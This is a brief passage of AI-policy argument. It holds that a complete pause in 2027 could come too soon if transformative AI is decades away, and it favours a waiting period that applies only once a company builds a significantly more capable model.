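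A slowdown could also come too soon. If transformative AI is twenty years away, a complete pause in 2027 would delay the benefits of AI, and researchers would learn little from it about the systems of 2046. A waiting period is less risky because it applies only when a company has built a significantly more capable model, so it would delay almost nothing if progress stalled.
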